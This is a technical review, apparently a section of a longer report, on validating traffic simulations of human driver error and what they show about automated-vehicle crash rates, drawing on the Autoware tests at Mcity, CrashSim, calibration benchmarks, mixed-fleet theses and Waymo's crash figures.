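Liu and colleagues then put an automated car into this traffic, running Autoware Universe, the latest version of an open-source Level 4 driving system that many researchers use. The car drove about 3,500 laps through Mcity's intersections and roundabouts, each ending in a crash or a completed circuit. The simulation took 936 hours of computing. The car's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

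The simulated human drivers are surrounded by drivers with the same lapses and crash about three times per million miles, so nearly all of Autoware's crashes come from encounters that the simulated humans handle without crashing. Autoware crashes so often that the tester did not need importance sampling. An ordinary simulation would produce 100 Autoware crashes in about 33,000 miles, a thousandth of the distance needed for a car as safe as a human driver.

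Sun and colleagues had earlier reported, in 2025, 4.16 crashes per thousand miles over about 6,000 laps, or roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The reported computing time is 936 hours for both tests, so the later one may be a new analysis of the same runs. More than half of the change from 2,000 to 1,000 times comes from the human rate used for comparison, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, rather than from Autoware's own crash rate.

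The test also turned up specific faults:

- **Stuck in a roundabout.** When another car edged in while entering, Autoware planned a new path around it, hit an internal error and stopped for good. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other. The team reported it and Autoware's developers fixed it.
- **Insisting on right of way.** Autoware did not slow for a driver who was clearly about to enter a roundabout without yielding. It reacted only once the other car was in its path, which led to several crashes.
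- **Ignoring other drivers' red lights.** While turning left on green, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car on the cross street. Its prediction module had assumed that the car would drive through its red light, because the module does not use signal information. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation.

Sun and colleagues describe a crash involving two successive human errors. A driver cut in, and Autoware braked to a standstill. It then moved off so slowly that the driver behind, who failed to react, ran into it. The method suits such cases well because Autoware would have passed a test that scripted only the cut-in.

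The true crash rate would probably be higher, at least on this route, because the measured rate leaves out some failures. Autoware received the true position of every other road user directly from the simulation, so it could not miss a pedestrian or mistake a shadow for a car. On a real road it would have to find them with its own cameras and laser scanners. The team also excluded laps in which the simulation or the car behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck. A car that stops permanently in a real roundabout blocks traffic and may well get hit.

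Liu and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln, driven by the Autoware software, among virtual cars on the track at Mcity. In one run, a virtual driver ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit the virtual car. Autoware again received the virtual cars' true positions.

### A scripted test for comparison

Alongside the traffic simulation, the team tested Autoware in 14 scripted situations, running dozens of versions of each three times. In most of them, the other road user follows a fixed course and does not react. Autoware passed a situation only if it never crashed in any run. It passed six situations in both the 2025 preprint and the 2026 paper, but only four of them were the same.

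| Situation | 2025: versions with a crash | 2026: runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Car in the next lane drifts over | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 2.6% |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 6.7% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0 of 50 | 0% |

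The crash rate from the traffic simulation is identical in both papers, so the team evidently repeated only the scripted part. Four of the fourteen pass-or-fail verdicts changed, which suggests that the verdicts depend heavily on which versions of a situation the testers choose.

The pedestrian results are more stable, and they show why the traffic simulation needs to include pedestrians' lapses as well as drivers'. Autoware always braked in time at crosswalks. Elsewhere, it did not start braking until 1.0 to 3.1 s after the situation began, usually braked too gently, and hit the pedestrian in most runs even though it had the pedestrian's exact position.

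### From one test car to a mixed fleet

The Michigan tests put one automated car among human drivers, so the automated share was close to zero. To study higher shares, a modeller would fit the lapse probabilities once, with human drivers only, and keep them fixed while replacing drivers with automated vehicles. Refitting at each share would push the simulated crash rate back to its recorded level and erase the effect under study.

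The importance sampling would have to change for whole fleets, since it targets only drivers who endanger one particular car, but the modeller may not need it. If 200 vehicles travel at 30 mph, they cover 6,000 miles in a simulated hour, and the 33 million miles needed for 100 crashes take about 5,600 simulated hours. This requires a lot of computing but is feasible with simple driver models, which run much faster than real time. It is hardly feasible if every automated vehicle runs a complete driving system like Autoware.

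The automated vehicles need lapses of their own, and after the Autoware results a modeller should vary their rate over a wide range.

### Building crashes from recorded ones

The Michigan driver errs by failing to respond, but real drivers often notice the danger at the last moment and brake or swerve before impact. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, start from records of these late reactions. Their program, CrashSim, divides a crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, emergency response and collision.

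CrashSim starts with an ordinary scene from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second recordings of city driving. An AI model that interprets images and text picks out a vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the test car, guided by US statistics on crash types. The program then looks for a similar scene in a library of crashes and near-crashes reconstructed from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded everyday driving. It applies the recorded vehicle's movements to the chosen vehicle, as distances and changes of direction every half second. Finally, a generator trained on normal traffic produces paths that fit the road for all the surrounding vehicles.

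Emergency response took up 32 percent of the sequence in the recorded crashes, 22 percent in CrashSim's crashes, and only 12 percent in CrashSim's crashes without the library. The records therefore help, but CrashSim's drivers still respond for too short a time. The mix of crash types was also close to the US statistics. About 9 percent of the generated crashes would have to change category to match them, compared with 28 percent without the AI model that interprets the scene. Part of this agreement comes from giving the AI model those statistics as guidance.

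Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes and tested five driving programs on them. On a common scale, the programs' scores differed by at most 0.08 in ordinary scenes but by up to 0.58 in the dangerous ones. Programs that had learned from data mostly crashed harder, while rule-based programs swerved erratically or failed to complete their routes.

CrashSim cannot estimate a crash rate, because it builds each scene to be dangerous and has no weights to convert the results into crashes per mile. Each scene was generated around the test car's original recorded path, and the same scenes were used for all five programs. The team leaves more reactive surrounding traffic to future work. For a study of mixed traffic, the recorded braking is the most useful part. A modeller could use it to decide how Michigan's simulated drivers respond once a lapse ends,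 which affects impact speed and therefore how serious the crash is.

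## Checking a simulation against real conflicts and crashes

A modeller who fits error rates to crash records, as the Michigan team did, needs other data to check whether the simulated drivers make errors the way people do. The table lists five checks, starting with those whose data are easiest to get.

| Check | Real data | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow and speed | Counts and speeds from road detectors | The right amount of traffic moves at the right pace | How any single driver behaves |
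| Single trajectories | Recorded paths of individual vehicles | Drivers follow, brake and change lanes like people | Whether they fail like people |
| Conflicts | Near misses seen on site or on video | Close encounters happen as often, and in the same places | How many of them end in a crash |
| Crash counts | Police or insurance records | The total is right, or dangerous sites rank high | Why the crashes happen |
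| Crash types and severity | Detailed crash investigations | Roughly the right mix of errors | How the mix changes with automation |

Passing a later check doesn't make up for skipping an earlier one. If the simulated traffic is too light, for example, a modeller can still match the recorded crash rate by making the drivers err too often.

### Traffic flow and speed

Many modellers compare flows with the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers. With *S* for the simulated and *R* for the real number of vehicles per hour at a counting point, it is

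$$GEH=\sqrt{\frac{2(S-R)^2}{S+R}}$$

A common rule is to accept a model if the GEH is 5 or less at 85 percent or more of the points. If the real flow is 1,200 vehicles an hour, the simulated flow can be about 170 vehicles an hour lower and still meet the GEH limit.

Alonso and colleagues applied the rule to their simulations of two road networks in Santander, with 20 counting points in each. Both networks scored exactly 85 percent. The busier one passed even though the simulated flow at one point was 796 vehicles an hour and the real flow was 1,196, a GEH of 12.7. The printed flows for two other points in that network don't match the GEH values beside them. The flows are probably misprints, because if they were correct, both points would fail, and so would the network.

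Some safety studies check only their simulated traffic volumes against real data. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing traffic safety analysis with digital twin technology*, added tyre friction and visibility to a SUMO simulation of a highway in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. They found a potential crash at a traffic light when the road was slippery. They checked the simulated volumes against real counts but did not compare the safety results with records of conflicts or crashes. Traffic counts can't show whether real drivers on a slippery road would brake as late as the simulated ones.

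### The calibration illusion

Researchers increasingly let an algorithm search for the parameter values that bring a simulation closest to the detector data. In an August 2026 working paper, Hickert and colleagues argue that this "automatic" calibration is largely an illusion, because researchers still decide by hand which parameters the algorithm may change and within what limits, and often use local knowledge to set the starting conditions. Publications rarely report these decisions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good fit comes from the algorithm. Researchers also seldom test new methods against old ones. Only one of the new methods the team reviewed came with a comparison against more than one earlier method.

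The team built a benchmark called AutoTune, in which the published code is the whole method and no unreported tuning can help. It contains three highway simulations in SUMO:

- a 1.3 km road with an on-ramp and 400 vehicles over eight minutes
- three miles of Interstate 24 in Tennessee in one direction, with 4,000 vehicles over an hour
- four miles of the same highway in both directions, for which researchers have recorded the paths of about 600,000 vehicles

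The paper gives full scores only for the small network so far. Its target data come from a simulation, so a perfect match is possible in principle. The table shows the average errors, and lower is better. The headway error measures how far the simulated headways would have to shift, on average, to match the target distribution.

| Method | Vehicle counts | Headways | Speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default settings | 5.1 | 30.7 | 39.8% |
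| Intelligent Driver Model fitted to single trajectories | 5.9 | 27.8 | 32.9% |
| Genetic algorithm, which recombines the best parameter sets | 4.4 | 23.4 | 9.6% |
| SPSA, which changes all parameters slightly at random and follows the improvement | 3.6 | 23.5 | 18.1% |
| Simulation-in-the-loop, a global search using detector data | 3.7 | 18.1 | 5.2% |

The best method cut the speed error by 87 percent but the headway error by only 41 percent, and headways matter more for safety when drivers have lapses of attention. The method also gives every driver the same parameters, so its simulated traffic has no habitual tailgaters. Fitting the car-following model to single trajectories improved the headways only slightly and made the counts worse than with SUMO's defaults.

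Hickert and colleagues found that a 10 percent change in a setting that modellers usually leave out of calibration, such as the length of the time step, could more than double the error in the speeds. SUMO also uses the time step as the driver's reaction time unless the user sets another value, so a modeller who changes the step for faster computing also changes how late the drivers brake. When the team added 5 percent measurement noise to the small network's detector data, the quality of the calibrated simulation fell quickly.

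On the large network, none of the methods reproduced stop-and-go waves reliably, and in some simulations the waves vanished. This may be acceptable to a planner who only wants to know how many vehicles the road can carry, but it removes many of the sudden slowdowns in which an inattentive driver runs into the car ahead, which matter in a safety study. If the modeller then raises the lapse rate until the simulation matches the recorded number of crashes, the simulated drivers will be more careless than real ones because the simulated traffic is too smooth.

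### Single trajectories

Trajectory checks compare how individual vehicles move. Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues (2017) tried a set of these checks for the US Department of Transportation in *Proof of Concept for the Trajectory-Level Validation Framework for Traffic Simulation Models*. They compared an existing model of Interstate 80 in Berkeley, California, with vehicle paths recorded there during half an hour of the evening peak.

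| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Collisions and near-crashes | About 1,000 times as frequent in the model |
| Braking | Harder than 2 g about once every 10 vehicle miles, although cars can manage only about 1 g |
| Lane changes | Most simulated drivers changed lanes at least once, while most real drivers stayed in their lane |
| Risk taken when changing lanes | Similar |
| Variation in acceleration | Much greater in the model |

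The team doesn't name the program and warns that the results don't represent it or well-calibrated models. The results do show how badly a model can fail at this level. Braking at 2 g is a particular problem in models of driver error because a simulated driver can notice danger far too late and still stop.

Recorded trajectories contain measurement errors. Times-to-collision below 1 s were much more common in the raw recordings than in a corrected version of the same data. A simulation calibrated to the raw recordings would reproduce risky driving that came from these errors.

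A driver model fitted to recorded trajectories may not reproduce them. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tests a type of driver model that an automated car could use to predict the people around it. The study fitted the model to each of 3,279 recorded lane changes, then ran it in the same situation. The simulated driver crashed or left the road in 41.7 percent of cases and kept unrealistic distances from other vehicles in the rest. The study recommends checking the model's choice of manoeuvre before its timing and safety margins, because drivers keep different margins in different manoeuvres.

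### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. It contains two reference drivers, which are formulas for how a competent and careful person would respond when, for example, another car cuts in. An automated system should do at least as well as these reference drivers. A modeller could also use the formulas to represent human drivers in a simulation of mixed traffic, so it matters whether they match how people drive.

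In *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Olleja (2024) tested two reference drivers on cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash on real roads. The simulation replayed each event with a reference driver in place of the person. One generally reacted later than the people had, while the other reacted substantially earlier.

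For example, suppose a car cuts in 20 m ahead of another while travelling 10 m/s slower, and the driver behind brakes at 6 m/s² after reacting.

| Reaction time | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Clear by 6.7 m |
| 1.0 s | Clear by 1.7 m |
| 1.5 s | Collision at 6.3 m/s |

An automated car that reacts after 0.5 s prevents a crash when compared with a simulated human who needs 1.5 s, but not when compared with one who also needs 0.5 s. The simulation therefore overstates the benefit of automation if its reference driver reacts later than real drivers do, and understates it if that driver reacts earlier.

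All the drivers in Olleja's data avoided a crash, so the sample leaves out the drivers who are slowest to react. It is a fair standard for a "competent and careful" driver, and the reference driver reacts too late to meet it. The reference driver may still be closer to an average driver than the comparison suggests. BMW's tests on three near-crashes, described earlier, also leave out drivers who crashed.

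### Do simulated conflicts match observed ones?

The number of simulated conflicts depends on the program, which is a basic difficulty in checking them against real ones. For its 2008 report, the Federal Highway Administration had the same intersections modelled in four programs and counted the conflicts with SSAM. The table shows the morning peak hour totals for two of the programs.

| Program | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | Ratio |
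|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 181 | 2.1 |
| Aimsun | 271 | 997 | 3.7 |
| Paramics | 427 | 565 | 1.3 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 2,242 | 1.03 |

All four programs rank intersection 2 as more dangerous, but their estimates range from almost the same number of conflicts as the other intersection to nearly four times as many. Estimates of how much automation reduces conflicts could similarly depend on the program used.

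Researchers have since calibrated simulations to conflicts observed on real roads. Konrad, Dabiri and colleagues (2025), in *Cycling safety assessment in microscopic traffic simulation*, describe several studies of car traffic in which the simulated and observed numbers of conflicts agreed well. But in one of these studies, by Guo and colleagues (2019), the simulated conflicts happened in the wrong places. Konrad and colleagues also cite Andrew Tarko's warning that exposure alone may explain the good overall fit. More vehicles lead to more conflicts on the road and in the simulation, so the two counts rise and fall together even if the simulated drivers behave very differently from real ones.

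Comparing simulated and real conflicts and crashes by location is a stricter test of a simulation than comparing totals. A modeller can also compare hours with similar traffic volumes, which removes most of the effect of exposure.

Few safety studies calibrate or validate their simulations. Of the 42 simulation studies of cycling safety that Konrad and colleagues reviewed, six calibrated their models for safety and three validated them. Many reused car-following models with different parameter values for cyclists, although cyclists ride against traffic, overtake within a lane and turn left in two stages. *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, by Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues, describes a similar problem for cars. Common simulation programs were made to study traffic flow and lack some parts that safety analyses need, and published results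 from the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM) do not agree.

### Crash counts at 83 intersections

The largest early test compared SSAM's conflicts with real crashes at 83 signalised intersections in British Columbia, Canada. Engineers modelled each in VISSIM, simulated the morning peak hour five times and compared the average number of conflicts with insurance claims. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a summary published in 2009, gives the main results:

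- Conflicts explained 41 percent of the variation in crashes between the intersections.
- The rank correlation between conflicts and crashes was 0.463, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
- A formula that used only the average daily traffic explained 68 percent of the variation in crashes.

A rank correlation of 0.463 means that, in a randomly chosen pair of the intersections, the one with more simulated conflicts also has more crashes about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance.

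The comparison with traffic volume is the most important result, because a planner can count vehicles without building a simulation. The test put SSAM at a slight disadvantage, since the volume formula used traffic over the whole day and the simulation covered one hour. Even so, it gives no evidence that simulated conflicts predict crashes better than traffic counts do. Simulated conflicts remain useful for comparing designs that carry the same traffic, which a volume formula can do only if engineers have crash records for similar designs.

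The project also tested that use by comparing 11 pairs of designs with established crash-prediction formulas. Often one design had more conflicts but the other's were more severe, so which design looked safer depended on how the analyst weighed number against severity.

### Crash records in Santander

Alonso and colleagues compared the zombie-driver method with police records from 2016 to 2018. They divided the two Santander networks into 56 areas, each an intersection, a roundabout or a stretch of road. The city-centre network had 287 accidents and the quieter one 130. The team simulated one morning hour of each network 30 times and projected lapses of 3 s. The table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, then the rank correlation, between each indicator and the number of accidents in an area.

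| Indicator | City centre | Quieter network |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie driver: number of collisions | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Zombie driver: total Delta-V | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| Zombie driver: total energy | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Zombie driver: expected deaths | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
| SSAM: number of conflicts | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| SSAM: average time-to-collision | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.32 / 0.35 |
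| SSAM: average post-encroachment time | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.30 |

The best zombie-driver indicator outperformed the conflict count in both networks, but the best indicator differed between them. The number of collisions did best in the city centre but worse than most of the others in the quieter network. A planner has to choose an indicator before knowing the accidents, so a fair comparison uses the same one for both networks. The team recommends total Delta-V, which outperformed the conflict count in both. The performance of total energy varied even less between the two networks.

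The margin is uncertain because each network has only 28 areas. With a sample of that size, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value between about 0.43 and 0.85, and a correlation of 0.46 with a true value between about 0.10 and 0.71.

The low scores for time-to-collision and post-encroachment time are weak evidence of how well those measures work. A longer average time-to-collision should go with fewer accidents, so the correlation should be negative. It came out positive partly because the team entered zero wherever the program gave no average. This happened in 11 of the 28 areas in the quieter network. Most of those areas had no conflicts, so the zeros made the safest areas look the most dangerous.

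The team did not test traffic volume as a rival predictor, so exposure may explain part of the success here too. It also compared expected deaths with the total number of accidents, which leaves unclear whether the method can identify where serious accidents happen. In both networks, the regression formulas that combine five indicators predict fewer accidents as simulated collisions increase, if the other indicators stay the same. This typically happens when indicators are closely related and the sample is small, so these formulas should not be used to forecast accidents on a new road. Alonso and colleagues say that 3.6 km of road is too little for a definite conclusion.

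Another study from 2020, *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation*, tests the method on crash records at intersections, with lapses of 5 s instead of 3 s. It uses regression models in which the effect of an indicator can vary from one intersection to the next. This is realistic, but it makes forecasts for an unbuilt intersection less certain, because the effect there is unknown. The study starts from about fifteen indicators, including the average, total and maximum crash energy, and has a procedure for selecting the most statistically significant ones. With so many candidates, some will fit the records by chance, so the selected indicators need testing at intersections not used in the selection.

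### Crash types and severity

A simulation can match the total number of crashes while getting the types wrong. In the Canadian test, simulated conflicts correlated with real crashes for rear-end and lane-change conflicts, but not for crossing conflicts, such as those between a left-turning car and an oncoming car. The first three intersections in the Federal Highway Administration's list averaged between 41 and 63 rear-end conflicts an hour and no crossing conflicts.

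The engineers' model settings probably contributed. To reduce false crashes, they had raised the minimum gap for turning cars from VISSIM's default of 3 s to 5 s, which also made every driver too careful to turn in front of someone. In a study of mixed traffic, such a model would show no benefit from automated vehicles that judge gaps better than people.

Simulated crashes should also be checked for severity, a known weakness of making drivers unresponsive. Olleja replaced the drivers in data from near-crashes and everyday driving with ones who did not respond. The resulting crashes were very different from reconstructions of real crashes, and less severe. Olleja advises against generating crashes from such data. The zombie-driver method does something similar to simulated everyday traffic, so its crash energies need to be compared with real impact speeds before being used to estimate injuries.

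### Two error models with the same crash rate

The Michigan simulation matched real crash counts by fitting, and the power-law simulation roughly matched them without fitting. The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows why matching crash counts isn't enough to predict the effect of automation.

Two cars travel at 25 m/s with a gap of *s* metres. The leader brakes at 4 m/s² while the follower is distracted, and the lapse lasts another *t* seconds. During that time the gap shrinks by 2*t*² metres and the closing speed reaches 4*t*. The follower then brakes at 8 m/s² and needs a further 2*t*² metres to match the leader's speed. The cars therefore collide if

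$$4t^2 > s \qquad\text{or}\qquad t > \tfrac12\sqrt{s}$$

With a gap of 25 m, the critical time is 2.5 s.

Assume that the lengths of lapses follow an exponential distribution with mean *τ*. The chance that a lapse in progress will last at least *t* seconds more is then $e^{-t/\tau}$, however long it has already lasted. If a driver is distracted for a fraction *f* of the time, the number of crashes is proportional to

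$$f\,e^{-\sqrt{s}/(2\tau)}$$

One modeller gives drivers many short lapses averaging 0.5 s, and another gives them a few long lapses averaging 2 s. Both adjust *f* until their drivers, all following at 25 m, crash at the recorded rate. They then simulate a road where half the cars are automated and never cause a rear-end crash, while the remaining human drivers copy the automated cars by following at 16 m.

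| | Many short lapses | Few long lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time distracted | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| Lapses per hour | about 610 | about 4 |
| Crashes, all human, 25 m gap | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes, all human, 16 m gap | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Crashes, all human, 36 m gap | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Crashes, half automated, humans at 16 m | 1.36 | 0.64 |

Two models fit the crash records perfectly, but one predicts that automation raises rear-end crashes by 36 percent and the other predicts that it cuts them by 36 percent. The predictions differ because a short lapse is dangerous only at a short gap, whereas a long one is dangerous at almost any gap.

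The same problem arises when the crashes in two models come from different types of driver error, because automated cars can avoid crashes caused by some types more easily than others.

### Tests that tell the models apart

The two models in the example differ in several things that researchers can observe:

| Test | Many short lapses | Few long lapses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time distracted | 8.5% | 0.2% | Cameras that record where drivers look |
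| Crashes in which the follower never braked | 13% | 60% | Reconstructed crashes |
| Near misses per crash | 1.7 | 0.3 | Recordings of everyday driving |

The second row follows from the same formulas. A follower who does nothing hits the leader when 2*t*² reaches 25 m, after 3.5 s. If the lapse lasts between 2.5 and 3.5 s, the follower brakes but still crashes, and if it lasts longer, the follower crashes without braking. In the last row, a near miss is a lapse of between 2.0 and 2.5 s after which the follower stays clear of the leader by less than 9 m.

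Braking before impact is probably the best test because it uses crashes that have already happened. According to Olleja, some in-depth crash databases contain the vehicles' movements for about the last five seconds. Twenty suitable rear-end crashes would usually be enough to choose between the models if they differ as much as in this example, where one predicts no braking in about three of the twenty and the other in about twelve.

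Real drivers have both short and long lapses, so the records may fall in between. If 35 percent of the crashes happened without braking, about half would come from each kind of lapse. The number of crashes would then barely change in the example with half the cars automated. A modeller can use the braking data this way to set the mix of lapses, but then needs another quantity, such as near misses per crash, to test it.

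Recorded crashes also vary by headway, speed and road type. A modeller can fit the error rates on some roads, then predict crashes on others where drivers follow at different distances. The two models above would give different forecasts for those other roads, even though they agree on roads like those used for fitting.

The test closest to the real question is to predict the effect of a change that has already happened, such as the spread of automatic emergency braking. The modeller fits the simulated drivers to crash records from before the change, adds the new system to the share of cars known to have had it, and compares the forecast with later records. Because such systems take years to reach enough cars, and roads, phones and traffic change in the meantime, the comparison should concentrate on the crash types that the system can affect and use the others as a control.

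## Reading results as the share of automated vehicles grows

Most simulations that vary the automated share leave out human error, and most that include human error put a single automated car among human drivers, as Liu and colleagues did. Mu and colleagues varied the share of connected cars but measured platoon spacing, not safety. Two master's theses, one from Delft and one from Chalmers, come closest to both varying the automated share and including human error. In some of their simulations, safety improves steadily as the automated share grows, but in one it worsens until about half the vehicles are automated.

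### Distraction at an on-ramp

In *Transitioning to autonomous driving*, Poland (2024) simulated 2 km of two-lane motorway with an on-ramp in OpenTrafficSim, which includes van Lint and Calvert's workload model. Overloaded drivers also slow down and leave more room. The fleets mix vehicles from Level 0 to Level 3, and only Level 0 drivers have a reaction time. Human drivers aim for headways of 0.6 to 1.8 s, Level 1 and 2 vehicles for 0.8 to 1.5 s, like current adaptive cruise control, and Level 3 vehicles for 0.5 to 1.1 s.

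Poland wanted phone calls and similar tasks to occupy a quarter of human drivers at any moment. Each task lasts 10 s, and the published rule starts a new one after an average of 40 s without one, so the true share is 10 s in every 50 s, or 20 percent. Some runs add a roadside distraction next to the merge, such as a crash on the other carriageway, which affects every human driver within sight. The safety measure is the number of times the program recorded a time-to-collision below 0.5 s.

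| Level 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Critical values | With roadside distraction | Expected if only the number of human drivers mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 502 | 442 | 502 |
| 80 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 152 | 99 | 402 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 / 0 | 39 | 51 | 301 |
| 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 15 | 34 | 201 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 13 | 12 | 126 |
| no Level 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Replacing a fifth of the human drivers with Level 1 vehicles removed 70 percent of the critical values, so the new vehicles must also have changed how the remaining people drove. The Level 1 vehicles' longer headways slowed traffic around the merge, and the drop in flow once congestion set in grew from 24 to 30 percent. Part of the safety gain is therefore probably a side effect of congestion.

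The roadside distraction lowered the count when at least 80 percent of the drivers were human and raised it at 60 and 40 percent. Poland suggests that extra caution protects distracted drivers when everyone around them is distracted too, but not in varied traffic. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The program checks every time step, so one long close encounter counts several times, and the difference between counts of 15 and 34 may come from a handful of encounters. The distraction was also mild, because the model adds just enough demand to push a driver over the overload threshold. Average saturation at the merge rose from 0.51 to 0.84, and on the awareness curve in the earlier worked example, a saturation of 0.84 reduces a driver's awareness by less than 2 percent.

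The most serious limitation of Poland's thesis is its short reaction times. Poland kept them between 0.17 and 0.6 s because longer ones caused so many collisions, but attentive drivers in rear-end situations average about 0.9 s. The simulated distracted drivers therefore react faster than most attentive people do, so the thesis is better evidence about how automation changes traffic near a merge than about crashes from inattention.

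### Two automated vehicles in one simulation

In *Safety evaluation of heterogeneous traffic*, Xiao (2020) used SUMO to simulate a straight, four-lane, 420 m stretch of road based on drone recordings of German motorways. The human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and a SUMO function distorts the gaps and speed differences they perceive. Xiao tried several sets of headway and lane-changing values and kept the set that best reproduced the lane changes and conflicts of 2,160 recorded vehicles. SUMO's default values had produced no lane changes or conflicts. Xiao then raised the automated share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, with 100 runs of 4,000 vehicles at each step.

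The thesis compares two types of automated vehicle. One follows the Intelligent Driver Model without errors, with a desired headway of 1 s instead of the 1.5 s used for human car drivers. The other uses cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), in which vehicles exchange data by radio and hold a constant time gap. Xiao defined a conflict as a time-to-collision below 3 s, twice the usual threshold, and also counted cases in which a vehicle needed to brake harder than 3.4 m/s².

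With the error-free model, conflicts fell as the share of automated vehicles grew. With CACC, they rose until about half the vehicles were automated and then fell. The thesis puts the share at which traffic with CACC becomes safer than all-human traffic at 80 or 90 percent in one chapter and above 70 percent in another.

The steady fall does not show that removing human error made the road safer, because the error-free vehicles also had a shorter headway and all aimed for the same speed. Studies without any human error have found similar falls. Xiao would have needed a further set of runs with the human errors switched off to isolate their effect. The road is also so short that a car at 120 km/h crosses it in about 13 s, which leaves little time for a misjudgement to develop into a conflict.

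Counting which vehicles follow which explains the early worsening under CACC better than Xiao's explanation, the lack of radio partners at low shares. That lack would explain why the benefit is missing, but not why conflicts increased.

### Why a curve falls, rises or stays flat

Suppose the two kinds of vehicle mix at random and *p* is the automated share. Human drivers then follow other human drivers in (1 − *p*)² of all pairs, and automated vehicles follow each other in *p*². In the remaining pairs, a human driver follows an automated vehicle or the reverse, and each of these combinations makes up *p*(1 − *p*) of the total. Set the conflict rate of a human behind a human to 1. Let *h* be the rate for a human behind an automated vehicle, *u* for an automated vehicle behind a human, and *a* for two automated vehicles. Then

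$$\text{relative conflicts} = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)(h+u) + p^2a$$

When automated vehicles are a small share of traffic, conflicts rise if *h* + *u* is greater than 2 and fall if it is smaller. The values in this table are illustrative.

| Pattern | *h* | *u* | *a* | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Slight early worsening, large gain later | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
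| Little change | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Similar to Xiao's CACC | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.90 |

The last row returns to its starting value when 80 percent of vehicles are automated. Pairs of one automated and one human-driven vehicle are most common when half the vehicles are automated, so a curve that peaks near there suggests that the danger comes from interactions between the two kinds. The relative-crash formula earlier in the report can't produce such a peak when automated vehicles err less than people, because it assumes that automated vehicles never provoke human errors.

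A high *h* can come from automated vehicles braking hard. Suppose a human driver follows 14 m behind an automated car at 50 km/h. If the automated car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard, the cars collide if the follower takes longer than 1.0 s to react. If the automated car slows at 3 m/s² and the follower brakes at 6 m/s², they collide only if the reaction takes longer than about 2.2 s. With the rear-end reaction times that Kuang and colleagues use, about a third of drivers are too slow in the first case and about one in 800 in the second. A simulated driver with no reaction time avoids both collisions, so a model without human error can omit this mechanism entirely. Lengyel and colleagues (2020), whose work Poland reviews, describe a likely trigger, in which an automated vehicle brakes as soon as it reaches a lower speed limit and the driver behind doesn't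 expect it.

Short following distances raise *u*, because the automated vehicle has less room if the human driver ahead does something unexpected. They also make platoons hard to merge into. Ten cars, each 4.5 m long, with gaps of 12.5 m form a platoon about 160 m long. A driver on an on-ramp travelling at 20 m/s, 5 m/s slower than the platoon, has to either force a way in or wait about 31 s for it to pass. In that time the driver travels more than 600 m, which is longer than most acceleration lanes. Seraj (2022), in *Mobility and Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, likewise found that long, closely spaced platoons carried more traffic with some loss of safety.

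The formula assumes that the four rates stay constant. That assumption did not hold in Poland's results, where the human drivers' own rate fell as traffic slowed. Modellers can check it by recording the follower and the leader in every conflict and reporting the four rates at each share of automated vehicles.

### Driverless cars on real roads

The largest record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates over more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same cities. It counts every crash its cars were involved in, regardless of fault. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

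| Crashes | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Waymo, about | Human drivers over the same distance, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With any injury | 82% | 841 | 185 | 1,030 |
| With an airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 78 | 435 |
| With a serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 3 | 58 |

Because there were only three serious crashes, chance matters, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The estimate for all injury crashes is much more precise.

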